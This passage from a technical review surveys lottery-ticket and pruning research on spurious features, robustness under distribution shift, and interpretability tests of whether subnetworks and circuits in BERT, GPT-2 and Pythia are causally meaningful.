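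The trained ticket reached accuracy similar to the dense network's, but with a different arrangement of patterns. During sparse training, the pattern for one clause moved from one neuron to another, which kept the first neuron from representing four clauses. In dense training, too, the promising patterns that failed to develop were mostly in neurons that already served many clauses. Competition between clauses for space in a neuron therefore helps determine which starting positions are useful.

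The circuit that grows from a ticket can differ from the one in the dense network, which bears on whether the ticket is a real component of that network. The paper's tasks contain no spurious feature, and the paper compares its findings to a cure that works in mice. A biased dense network would presumably also leave good starting positions for the spurious feature, so a mask based on the size of its trained weights could speed up the learning of both the spurious feature and the intended one.

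### The missing direct test

None of these studies takes the same tickets, measures both learning speed and worst-group accuracy, and compares them with random masks of equal sparsity.

| Study | Spurious feature | Measure of speed | Weights removed | Random control of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Carbin | no | steps to lowest validation loss | yes | yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | yes | epochs to a core correlation of 0.95 | no | no |
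| Park and colleagues | yes | accuracy over a fixed number of iterations | yes | no |
| Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick, arithmetic | no, but ambiguous examples | number of examples needed | no | yes |
| Minegishi and colleagues | no | steps to 95% test accuracy | yes | yes |

A direct test would be to train a dense network on biased data, extract masks at several sparsities, and retrain each subnetwork from the original or rewound weights. Random masks would need to keep as many weights in each layer as the extracted masks do, since layer sizes alone can account for much of a mask's effect. Every network, including the dense one, should be trained with the same loss, because reweighting the bias-conflicting examples has a large effect by itself.

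The test should record when each network reaches a fixed worst-group accuracy and when its average loss reaches a minimum. These two times could rank the same masks in opposite orders, because a subnetwork that keeps the spurious connections may reach a low average loss first. The test should also record how many steps the mask search took. A subnetwork that saves 1,000 steps of retraining after a 2,000-step search has not made training faster, though it may still reveal something about the network's structure.

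## Transfer and robustness tests of pruned models

People usually prune networks to make them smaller, not to remove spurious features. Testing pruned networks on other data shows how ordinary pruning affects their reliance on these features. Some researchers retrain the subnetwork on the new data to test whether the mask is useful beyond the dataset that produced it. Others apply the trained subnetwork to new data without retraining it, to see whether pruning changed the features it uses.

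Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2022, and its main language model, BERT, is tiny by current standards. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described below also use small networks.

### Tickets retrained on other kinds of text

In *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) trained small convolutional networks to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. They used 20,000 reviews from each of five domains, which were books, electronics, films, CDs and home goods. Electronics and home goods had the most similar word frequencies, and CDs and home goods the least similar.

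They ran iterative magnitude pruning in each domain for 20 rounds, removing 35% of the remaining weights each time, until about 0.02% were left. They then moved masks from a source domain to a target domain, in nine pairings, and trained on the target domain's reviews. The comparison had three parts:

- a ticket found in the target domain, with its original starting weights
- the source domain's mask, with the starting weights from the source domain
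- the source domain's mask, with new random weights.

Masks from books and electronics reduced accuracy by 3–5% at sparsities up to 90%. Masks from CDs did better than the target domain's own tickets, even above 99% sparsity, although the dense network had done worst on CDs. Desai and colleagues could not explain this and say it may be a coincidence. Starting weights made little difference up to about 96% sparsity. Beyond that, accuracy with new weights fell faster and varied more between runs.

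Desai and colleagues conclude that the masks reflect a general bias of neural networks and do not just fit one domain. But they didn't compare against a random mask, so the experiment can't show how much the pattern of connections matters. The network has about four million weights, roughly four-fifths of them in the embedding table, and a random tenth of all the weights might also have learned the task. Every subnetwork also trained on the target domain, where it could pick up that domain's own spurious features.

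### Tickets moved between image datasets

Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019), in *One ticket to win them all*, ran a larger experiment that did include random masks. They used six image datasets, from small pictures of clothing and house numbers to ImageNet and Places365, a large set of scenes. They found tickets on one dataset with up to 30 rounds of pruning, replaced the last layer to match another dataset's classes, and trained on that dataset.

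Morcos and colleagues found that tickets from ImageNet and Places365 did nearly as well on every dataset as tickets found on that dataset. Tickets from small datasets transferred less well. Tickets from CIFAR-100 transferred better than tickets from CIFAR-10, which has the same number of training images but a tenth of the classes, so the number of classes also mattered. Tickets also transferred between optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, but they did worse than random tickets when few weights had been pruned.

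The way the random tickets were made weakens the idea that the winning tickets are special. The random tickets had new weights and a mask shuffled across the whole network, which changes how many weights each layer keeps. When Morcos and colleagues shuffled the mask only within each layer, accuracy fell much less. Much of a mask's value therefore lies in how it divides the weights among the layers.

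They also rewound the weights. For ImageNet, they rewound to the end of three passes through the data, or about 3.8 million images, which is equivalent to 77 passes through CIFAR-10. Part of the advantage of ImageNet tickets may therefore be ordinary pretraining. Extra pretraining can't explain the result for CIFAR-100, since both CIFAR tickets were rewound to the end of one pass through the same number of images.

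A mask that works for clothing, house numbers and scenes is unlikely to be the part of a network that computes a single feature, whether core or spurious. These results support a claim about trainability, and neither study tested data in which the spurious correlation no longer holds.

### Losses on rare classes and groups

Pruning can do harm even when it leaves average accuracy almost unchanged. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several sparsities, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They checked whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the average. The table shows their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

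| Sparsity | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

The test uses a 5% threshold, so about 50 classes would pass it by chance, and the number at 30% sparsity is only slightly higher. The effect is clear at 50% sparsity and above. More classes gained relative to the average than lost, but the losses were larger. Storing the weights at lower precision did less harm than heavy pruning, and the version that used only 8-bit integers had 119 affected classes.

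Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which the most common answer of the pruned networks differed from that of the dense ones. At 90% sparsity, these made up 10% of the ImageNet test images and 16% of those in CelebA. Many were also hard for people to classify. In a study with 85 people, 20% of these ImageNet images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and 44% required a fine distinction, such as rock crab against fiddler crab, compared with 9%. Some of the correct answers lost to pruning were therefore guesses about ambiguous images.

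The losses on CelebA matter more here because the hair-colour task has a known spurious feature, gender. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) measures how pruning affects subgroups on this task. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The false-positive rate, the share of negative examples that a network labels positive, rose by 13% overall, but by between 3% and 102% depending on the subgroup. The largest relative rise, from 1.1% to about 2.3%, was still small in absolute terms.

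*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that both dense and pruned networks amplify the biases in CelebA. It also reports that some of the dataset's labels are unreliable. For example, it is hard to judge from the mouth whether someone is wearing lipstick without indirect cues such as the person's gender.

This harm would be expected if rare examples depend on weights that matter little to average performance. Magnitude pruning does not account for groups, and CelebA's few blond men have little influence on which weights grow large.

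### When pruning improves robustness

Hooker and colleagues also found that pruned networks were more fragile on corrupted images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on ImageNet was lower than the dense network's by 40% in relative terms for images with one type of noise, and by 8% for images with altered brightness.

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that such losses come from the choice of pruning method. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10, using five networks, sparsities from 50% to 95%, and five runs of each combination. They then tested the pruned networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

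| Method | How it works | Robustness relative to the dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | prunes once after training, then trains briefly | lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | removes weights throughout training | lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | prunes in rounds, returning weights and learning rate to an early point | moderately higher |
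| Learning-rate rewinding | prunes in rounds, returning only the learning rate | moderately higher |
| Edge-popup | never trains the weights, but searches for a mask on random ones | much higher |
| Biprop | as edge-popup, but reduces the weights to two values | much higher |

Gradual pruning, the method that Hooker and colleagues used, also lost robustness here, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Learning-rate rewinding succeeded while keeping the trained weights, which suggests that the original weights are not the cause of the gains. The gains may instead come from repeating a full training schedule after each round of pruning, as both rewinding methods do, but Diffenderfer and colleagues say that they do not know why only some methods work. At high sparsity, the methods that search random weights did better when they started from a larger network.

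In one headline result, a pruned network at 96% sparsity, trained with heavy image augmentation, scored 91.2% on CIFAR-10-C, more than two points above a dense network trained with the same augmentation. The dense network had a different, smaller architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pruning.

Corruption of this kind also differs from a spurious correlation. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions, such as blur, to every class, whereas in Corrupted CIFAR-10, a similarly named benchmark for spurious features, the type of corruption is correlated with the label during training. A network that handles blur well could still rely on a pasture background to recognise cows.

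### Tickets trained on few images

Pruning does better when the training set is small. In *Sparse Winning Tickets are Data-Efficient Image Recognizers*, Varma, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class. With image augmentation, the dense network reached 43.8% accuracy and the best ticket 59.7%. With 10% of the training data or less, the tickets also outperformed the dense network on CIFAR-10-C and on a newer, harder set of images from the same classes.

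Small dense networks and randomly pruned ones also beat the full dense network when data were scarcest, so part of the gain comes from having fewer weights. The tickets beat both, even when the random masks kept the same number of weights in each layer. In another test, Varma and colleagues froze each network and trained a new last layer on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 23.7% for the ticket trained on 500 images, 4.9% for the dense network trained on the same images, and 20.8% for a dense network trained on all 50,000.

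Varma and colleagues also made versions of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had far fewer images than others, which is closer to the problem of rare groups. There the tickets gained only 0.2 to 1.6 points. The team chose the best of 16 sparsities using the same images on which they reported accuracy, and that choice alone could produce gains of this size, though not a gain of 16 points. These results do not contradict the losses that Hooker and colleagues found, because the tickets replaced a dense network that had too little data to train well.

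### BERT and the shortcuts in language tasks

Language tasks offer a direct test of spurious features, because researchers have built test sets that break known shortcuts. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, used three tasks:

| Task | Training data | Shortcut | Test set that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | MNLI | the sentences share many words | HANS |
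| Do two questions mean the same? | QQP | the questions share many words | PAWS |
| Does the evidence support a claim? | FEVER | the wording of the claim alone | FEVER-Symmetric |

Pretrained BERT has learned from general text but not from these tasks, so it normally needs fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues either fine-tuned BERT and then pruned it, pruned it and then fine-tuned the subnetwork, or pruned it without fine-tuning. They found masks by iterative magnitude pruning or by learning a mask on frozen weights, and learning the mask generally worked better.

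They also compared ordinary cross-entropy with a debiasing loss called product of experts. A simple classifier first learns to predict the label from the shortcut alone, for example from the number of shared words. Training then multiplies its probabilities by BERT's, rescales them to sum to one, and computes the loss on the result. If there are two classes and BERT gives each 50%, the combined probability of the right answer equals the shortcut classifier's. When that is 90%, BERT has little left to learn from the example. When it is 10%, the gradient on BERT's output is nine times as large.

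When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT normally and then pruned it with the ordinary loss, its scores on HANS and PAWS rose slightly. Pruning with the debiasing loss raised them more. At up to 70% sparsity, the subnetworks kept at least 95% of the dense network's score on ordinary test data. At 90%, performance fell sharply, although raising the sparsity gradually from 70% to 90% during the search recovered some of it. PAWS scores sometimes rose at these high sparsities, but only because the biased network did worse on PAWS than random guessing would. When they fine-tuned BERT with the debiasing loss from the beginning, the subnetworks matched the dense network at up to 70% sparsity but did not beat it.

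The other two orders help test whether the mask finds a solution that was already in the network. A masked pretrained BERT, with no fine-tuning, performed comparably to a fully fine-tuned BERT at sparsities up to 50%. With the debiasing loss, it was comparable to a BERT fine-tuned with that loss. The pretrained network had not been trained on the tasks, so the mask search must have built the classifier from general language features. Liu and colleagues write that a biased, fine-tuned BERT contains subnetworks that "already encode a less biased solution to the task". Their own result weakens this reading, because it shows that a mask search can build a solution that training had not. Fine-tuning still helped, since masks on the fine-tuned network did better overall.

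To find the upper limit on performance, Liu and colleagues added training data without the shortcut to the mask search. Masks on the fine-tuned BERT then scored nearly 100% on HANS at 20–70% sparsity, and their accuracy on ordinary data stayed close to the dense network's. But HANS builds its sentences from templates, so the masks may have learned the templates' patterns rather than a general way to avoid the shortcut. When Liu and colleagues instead took the subnetwork at its pretrained weights and fine-tuned it on MNLI with the ordinary loss, it scored nearly 90% on HANS at 50% sparsity. The mask limited how much of the shortcut the subnetwork learned, but the subnetwork still learned some of it.

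Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, ran a similar search on a fine-tuned BERT and, as a control, the same search with ordinary cross-entropy. Their debiasing loss gives less weight to examples that a deliberately weak model already classifies confidently. The table gives their scores in per cent when the weak model is a tiny version of BERT.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | FEVER | Symmetric |
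|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT | 84.4 | 62.0 | 92.1 | 44.3 | 85.7 | 64.1 |
| Mask, ordinary loss | 83.2 | 64.2 | 90.9 | 37.6 | 84.7 | 63.3 |
| Mask, debiasing loss | 82.2 | 67.9 | 89.6 | 44.3 | 85.0 | 63.4 |
| Retraining all weights, debiasing loss | 83.0 | 67.8 | 88.8 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 65.8 |

Pruning with the ordinary loss raised scores slightly on HANS, lowered them by almost seven points on PAWS, and changed them little on the third task. The debiasing loss accounted for most of the improvement on HANS, and retraining all the weights with that loss worked about as well as pruning with it. This matches the ablations on images, where reweighting mattered more than the mask.

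A mask aimed at one shortcut can increase reliance on another. On MNLI sentences in which negation words do not signal contradiction, the dense BERT scored 78.5% and the debiased mask in the table 74.0%. A mask based on a weak model that saw only the second sentence scored 79.0%, but only 64.3% on HANS. Meissner and colleagues present this as a strength because one can store several masks and switch between them, though this requires knowing which shortcut is at work.

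### Why the results disagree

The comparison by Diffenderfer and colleagues on a single dataset shows that the pruning method explains part of the disagreement, but the kind of shift matters at least as much. Blur and noise change the input without changing which features correlate with the label. A test on rare classes measures whether the network kept what it learned from few examples, while HANS reverses a pattern the network learned to use. Pruning can help with one of these and harm another, so a good score on CIFAR-10-C is poor evidence that a subnetwork relies less on a spurious feature.

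The level of sparsity also matters, and average accuracy may not reveal when a network has been pruned too far. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, examined which parts of an image a pruned network uses. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, pruned it by weight size, and reset the remaining weights to their starting values before retraining. Accuracy was 84.2% without pruning, 85.6% at 30% sparsity and 84.0% at 70%.

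They then made saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the answer. Light pruning concentrated the scores on fewer pixels. To check the maps, they removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how quickly accuracy fell. The largest improvement came at 20% sparsity with one method of making the maps and at 50–70% with another.

They also used a method that groups similar image patches into "concepts" and estimates how much each one affects the network's answer. For parachutes, the main concepts at 10–20% sparsity were still coloured canopies and sky. From 30%, these began to mix with water, folds of cloth and other textures, and the network relied more on the background. By 70%, most concepts were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy had barely changed.

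This fits the concern that a pruned network can keep its accuracy by relying on cues that happen to work in the test set. But the evidence is thin. The concept analysis covers one class and relies on visual inspection of the patches, and Suwal and colleagues didn't test the networks on parachutes with unusual backgrounds. Even the dense network's main concept included clear blue sky.

### Separate subnetworks for different kinds of data

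All these studies apply one mask to every input. In *Routing the Lottery*, Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026) learn a separate mask for each class, group of classes or recording environment. Starting from the same random weights for each subset of the data, they train the network, remove the smallest weights and reset the rest to their initial values, repeating until the mask is sparse enough. They then train the subnetworks together, each on its own subset. Each subnetwork updates only the weights in its mask, but weights that appear in several masks are shared.

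On CIFAR-10, each of ten subnetworks learned to recognise one class. At 25% sparsity, they reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, which is the average of the accuracy on images of the class and the accuracy on all other images. A single pruned network reached 71.1%, and ten separately pruned networks reached 71.2% with about nine times as many weights. At 75% sparsity, the subnetworks' lead over the ten separate networks shrank to about one percentage point.

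The comparison with the single network is not quite fair. That network predicts one class per image and was right about 48% of the time. Each specialised subnetwork only makes a yes-or-no prediction for its own class, and the subnetworks made many more positive predictions. They recognised 82% of the images of their class, but only 28% of their positive predictions were correct. Balanced accuracy favours this high recall despite the low precision. The separately pruned networks also make yes-or-no predictions, so they are the better comparison.

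The masks overlapped by 86% on average in the early layers and by 31% in the deep ones. In the deep layers, related classes such as cats and dogs shared slightly more weights than unrelated classes did. On CIFAR-10, when pruning passed about 70–80%, the masks became more alike and accuracy dropped sharply, which Stefański and colleagues call subnetwork collapse. They propose overlap as a warning sign that needs no labels. Their image reconstruction results are less clear, because they report in one place that overlap falls at high sparsity and in another that it rises.

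The most practical test was removing background noise from speech, with separate masks for indoor, outdoor and transport recordings. At 25% sparsity, the specialised masks improved the signal by 7.25 decibels and a single mask by 6.89. At 75% sparsity, the improvements were 6.99 and 6.97 decibels, so specialising the masks had almost no benefit.

This approach is the reverse of IRM's, because the masks adapt to each environment and choosing the right one requires knowing which environment an input comes from. With camera traps, a mask for each site could learn that site's background along with its animals. These masks might do well at the old sites, but a new site would have no mask.

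## Intervention tests of whether a subnetwork is causally meaningful

A subnetwork's high accuracy on unbiased data can't show whether the dense network already used it or the search created it. To find out, researchers have to intervene in the network, for example by deleting the subnetwork or changing its activations.

### Two meanings of "causal"

Papers on spurious correlations call a feature causal if it determines the label in the world, as the shape of an animal does. Papers on the inner workings of networks call part of a network causal if it produces some behaviour of the network. A subnetwork can be causal in either sense but not the other.

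Suppose a dense network receives a ground signal, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and a shape signal, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The network computes 3 × ground + 1 × shape and answers "cow" if the total is positive.

| Image | Dense network | Shape weight only | Ground weight only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 4 (cow) | 1 (cow) | 3 (cow) |
| Cow on sand | −2 (camel) | 1 (cow) | −3 (camel) |
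| Camel on sand | −4 (camel) | −1 (camel) | −3 (camel) |
| Camel on grass | 2 (cow) | −1 (camel) | 3 (cow) |

The subnetwork with only the shape weight is right every time, because it uses the feature that determines the label. But the shape weight plays no part in the dense network's answers, since deleting it changes none of them. The ground weight alone reproduces all four answers, including both mistakes, so it produces the dense network's behaviour, even though it uses a feature that doesn't determine the label.

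Here the shape weight had some effect in the dense network, since it moved the total by one point. A mask search might also find a subnetwork that does a calculation the dense network never did.

### Subnetworks of random networks

The main objection to treating a mask as a discovery comes from untrained networks. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019), all the weights, including those in the first and last layers, stay at their random starting values. The search method, edge-popup, trains only the scores that decide which weights to keep. On ImageNet, a random Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million weights contained a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights.

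That result used random weights that all had the same size within a layer and differed only in sign. With ordinary random weights, the subnetwork scored 68.0%, compared with 78.1% for the trained Wide ResNet-50. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, a wide enough random network contained a subnetwork as accurate as the whole network was after training. Ramanujan and colleagues found that accuracy peaked when the search kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and they point out that the number of possible subnetworks is largest when half the weights remain.

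Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that large enough random networks very probably contain such subnetworks. For any target network with bounded weights, a random network twice as deep and sufficiently wide will very probably contain a subnetwork whose output is within a chosen error ε of the target's on every input up to a fixed size. They show that, for each weight in the target, the random network is very likely to have a path whose two weights multiply to nearly the right value. The random network has to be very wide because any one path is unlikely to fit.

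Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) needed far less width in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* because they let several random weights add up to one target weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.73 and the random weights are 0.41, 0.54 and −0.22. The closest single weight is 0.54, off by 0.19. But 0.41 + 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.73, so if all three weights carry the same signal to the same place, keeping all of them gives exactly the target. If the target were 0.19, the mask would delete 0.54 and keep the other two.

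Each extra random weight doubles the number of subsets whose sums can be used to match a target. Twenty weights drawn between −1 and 1 lie about 0.1 apart on average. They have about a million subsets, whose sums all lie between −20 and 20, so the average gap between sums is at most 0.00004. The number of random weights needed to come within ε of a target therefore grows with log(1/ε), whereas matching the target with a single weight requires a number that grows with 1/ε. For a fixed error, the random network needs to be wider than a target network of width d and depth l only by a factor that grows with log(dl).

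Pensia and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a single random network contains approximations to every target network of a given size. It would contain a subnetwork that recognises cows by shape, one that uses the grass, and one that labels every cow a camel. The existence of a shape-based subnetwork is therefore not by itself evidence of what a network learned in training.

The objection is most serious when a large network does an easy task, such as classifying coloured digits, because the random network must be larger than the target. Even if a suitable subnetwork exists, a search may not find it. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find the best subnetwork.

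They also show that selecting whole neurons is much less powerful than selecting individual weights. In a two-layer random network, deleting neurons can achieve no more than training the output layer alone. BISE and the structured version of *Debiasing surgeon* both select whole units, so they have less room to build something new. But they select from a trained network, whose units are much more useful for this than random ones.

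Retraining a subnetwork can also make it differ from the dense network. Frankle and Carbin judged winning tickets by their test accuracy and by how soon their validation loss reached its minimum. Neither measure compares the ticket's answers with the dense network's, and two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of the images. Grosse and Backes found that no two tickets from the same starting weights gave the same outputs, and that their masks overlapped about as much as chance predicts. A functional lottery ticket has to differ from the dense network, since it should answer correctly where the dense network relies on the background.

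### Tests that answer the objection

No single test settles whether a subnetwork is a real part of a dense network, but several together can make a strong case.

| Test | Result expected of a real part | Why passing may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the subnetwork, with its weights unchanged | It produces the behaviour alone | Large random networks contain such subnetworks too |
| Delete only the subnetwork | The behaviour disappears and little else changes | Deletion can disturb the rest of the network |
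| Run the same search on a random network | The search fails | A different search might have succeeded |
| Repeat the search with other random seeds | The masks overlap far more than chance predicts | The search may favour one solution among many |
| Swap the subnetwork's internal signals between two inputs | The output changes as predicted | Signals from unrelated inputs may change it too |

In the cow and camel example, the dense network gives a cow on sand a total of −2. If a researcher runs a swap test by replacing only the ground signal with its value from a picture of grass, the total should rise to 4 and the answer should change to "cow". Replacing only the shape signal with a camel's should lower the total to −4 and leave the answer unchanged. Swaps can therefore measure how much each part contributes to the dense network's answers without removing any part.

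### Whether trained networks contain modules

Csordás and colleagues applied the first two tests to small networks trained on arithmetic. They wanted to know whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses weights when it needs the same function twice.

Networks learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input indicating which operation to perform. Masks learned separately for each operation shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden ones, and the mask for multiplication kept 3.8 times as many weights as the mask for addition. In a feedforward network, applying either mask mostly made the network perform that mask's operation, whichever one the input indicated. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

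Another network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d. It could have used the same computation for both, but it learned addition twice. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 1%.

| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | Recurrent: a + b | Recurrent: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
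| Everything except that mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |

The mask for a + b was enough to compute that sum but useless for the other, and deleting it mainly damaged performance on a + b. This is good evidence that each mask picked out a working part of the network. Csordás and colleagues also checked that the method can detect weights shared between the sums. When they copied the input and output weights so that the two pairs were indistinguishable to the hidden layers, the masks for the two sums overlapped almost completely in those layers.

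The same lack of reuse appeared in a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks, but the later layers shared less than 20% of their weights while the network still had unused capacity. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a network to send data from different places to one module because the same weights must both route and transform the data.

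In networks trained on CIFAR-10, they also found weights that served a single class. When they learned a mask with one class left out of the search data, accuracy on that class fell sharply but barely changed on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the networks tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often share a blue background. This suggests that some of the weights shared between classes respond to the background.

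Csordás and colleagues trained a network on all combinations of commands in a language task, then learned a mask on data that lacked some of those combinations. The subnetwork failed on the missing combinations, even though they followed the same rules as the others. Because a mask keeps the weights needed for the data it is learned on, a mask learned on digits in ten familiar colours could similarly delete weights that the network needs for an eleventh.

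To test whether the search is repeatable, they learned two masks for the same pair of image classes in each of 100 cases. On average, the masks shared 93% of the weights that either one contained. They had made the masks as sparse as they could, so chance is unlikely to explain so much overlap. But all these searches began with the same gate settings, so the method could also be reaching the same one of several possible solutions each time.

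Csordás and colleagues also discuss the objection from random networks. They argue that training has tuned a network's parts to its task, which leaves less room for a mask to create a different calculation. To check, they masked roughly half of a network's layers and left the rest intact. If the mask had changed the calculation, the masked and intact layers should no longer have worked together. Accuracy fell only slightly in most cases. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double-addition task, which may have combined several redundant routes that the mask cut in half. A smaller version behaved like the others. The test is clever but less direct than running the search on an untrained network.

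Their other safeguard, which matters more for spurious features, was to search only for functions that the network had already learned from its training data. A search for a robust subnetwork usually lacks this safeguard, because it looks for a digit classifier inside a network that mostly classifies by colour. The evidence that masks reveal real parts of the arithmetic networks therefore doesn't automatically carry over to robust subnetworks.

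### Random-network controls

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) examines which facts about grammar BERT learned from general text. The usual approach trains a small new network, called a probe, on BERT's internal signals, but the probe may learn the task itself. Cao and colleagues instead searched for a subnetwork within BERT by learning a mask over its neurons, along with a simple output layer. They repeated the search after resetting most of BERT to random weights, and again after also resetting its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word.

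| Task and method | Pretrained BERT | All but the embeddings random | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Sentence structure, probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people and places, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names of people and places, probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

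The scores in the first column mean little without the others. A mask reaches 93% on parts of speech, but it still reaches 88% when only the embeddings are intact, probably because the word alone often gives away its part of speech. The evidence is much better for sentence structure, where the score falls from 87% to 54%. Cao and colleagues conclude that a mask is less able than a probe to learn a task by itself. That is clearly true for names in a fully random network, but on parts of speech the mask did slightly better than the probe on both random versions.

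They also varied the number of yes-or-no choices in the mask. A mask that could only keep or delete whole matrices had 72 choices and still scored well on parts of speech and sentence structure. Seventy-two choices can encode little of a grammar, so most of the ability must have come from BERT and the output layer. A mask over single weights has tens of millions of choices. By this standard, BISE's success on CelebA with 3,840 gates is more persuasive than a similar score from a mask over 11 million weights would be, though 3,840 is still a lot.

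In the pretrained model, the masks for parts of speech were concentrated in earlier layers than those for sentence structure, and the masks for names were in later layers still. In the random model, the masks were spread evenly across layers. Location can therefore help distinguish a subnetwork that training created from one that the search assembled.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who study language models usually look for circuits, which are sets of a network's components and the connections between them that account for a behaviour. A circuit is effectively a subnetwork, and researchers often find the two by similar searches. If many different circuits explain a behaviour equally well, calling one of them "the" part responsible is misleading.

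Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In this network, 85 circuits gave the right answer on every validation example. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation such as "and" or "or" to each neuron.

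As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts are somewhat inflated as a measure of real disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if one contains the other. Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether uniqueness matters at all. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. For example, a user who wants better accuracy on cows on sand doesn't need the mask to be unique. Uniqueness does matter for the claim that the mask shows how the dense network works.

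Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. Their main task is to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary gave a drink to" with the right name. They learned masks over connections with the same Gumbel-sigmoid method as Csordás and colleagues, and added a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier mask. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name every time with all other connections deleted. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total.

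Chen and colleagues explain this with the subset-sum idea. Many connections contribute to the output, so different sets of them can add up to nearly the same result. If the right name scores well above the others, small differences in the sum don't change the answer.

They conclude that there is no common core, but their results are consistent with one. The two circuits share about twice as many connections as two random sets of the same sizes would, which is about 46. In 20 searches without the penalty, 20 connections appeared in every circuit, whereas random sets the size of those circuits would almost never all share even one. With the penalty, 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, and those 11 alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. Three connections were enough for 86.7%.

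Removing any one of those three from the full model had almost no effect, while removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, it found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task, but it found good ones after they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. So a circuit may have a small core that recurs and a large remainder that varies with the search, and the core may depend on how the task is defined.

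The choice of loss also changed how much the circuits overlapped. With another search method, masks trained only to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6.4% between runs, while masks trained to match all of the full model's output probabilities overlapped by at least 34%. Requiring a circuit to copy the dense network closely thus rules out many alternatives. A search for a robust subnetwork can't fully impose that requirement, because the subnetwork is meant to give different answers from the dense network.

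Circuits with different connections can perform the same calculation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model must continue a sequence it has already seen, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D A B C". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with common words also helped with rare words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

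Makou and colleagues then swapped internal signals between inputs with common and rare words, and the signals proved interchangeable. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to follow two different rules. This control makes the main result much more credible, since a method that never finds differences would also make all the circuits look alike. It also suggests that when masks differ between seeds, one could keep only the weights that most searches choose and test those.

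### What deleting a part can hide

The removal test has two weaknesses that bear directly on masks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, then compared the damage from deleting each circuit with the damage from deleting a random set of the same size and make-up. For most tasks, deleting the circuit did more harm, which is the usual evidence that a circuit matters.

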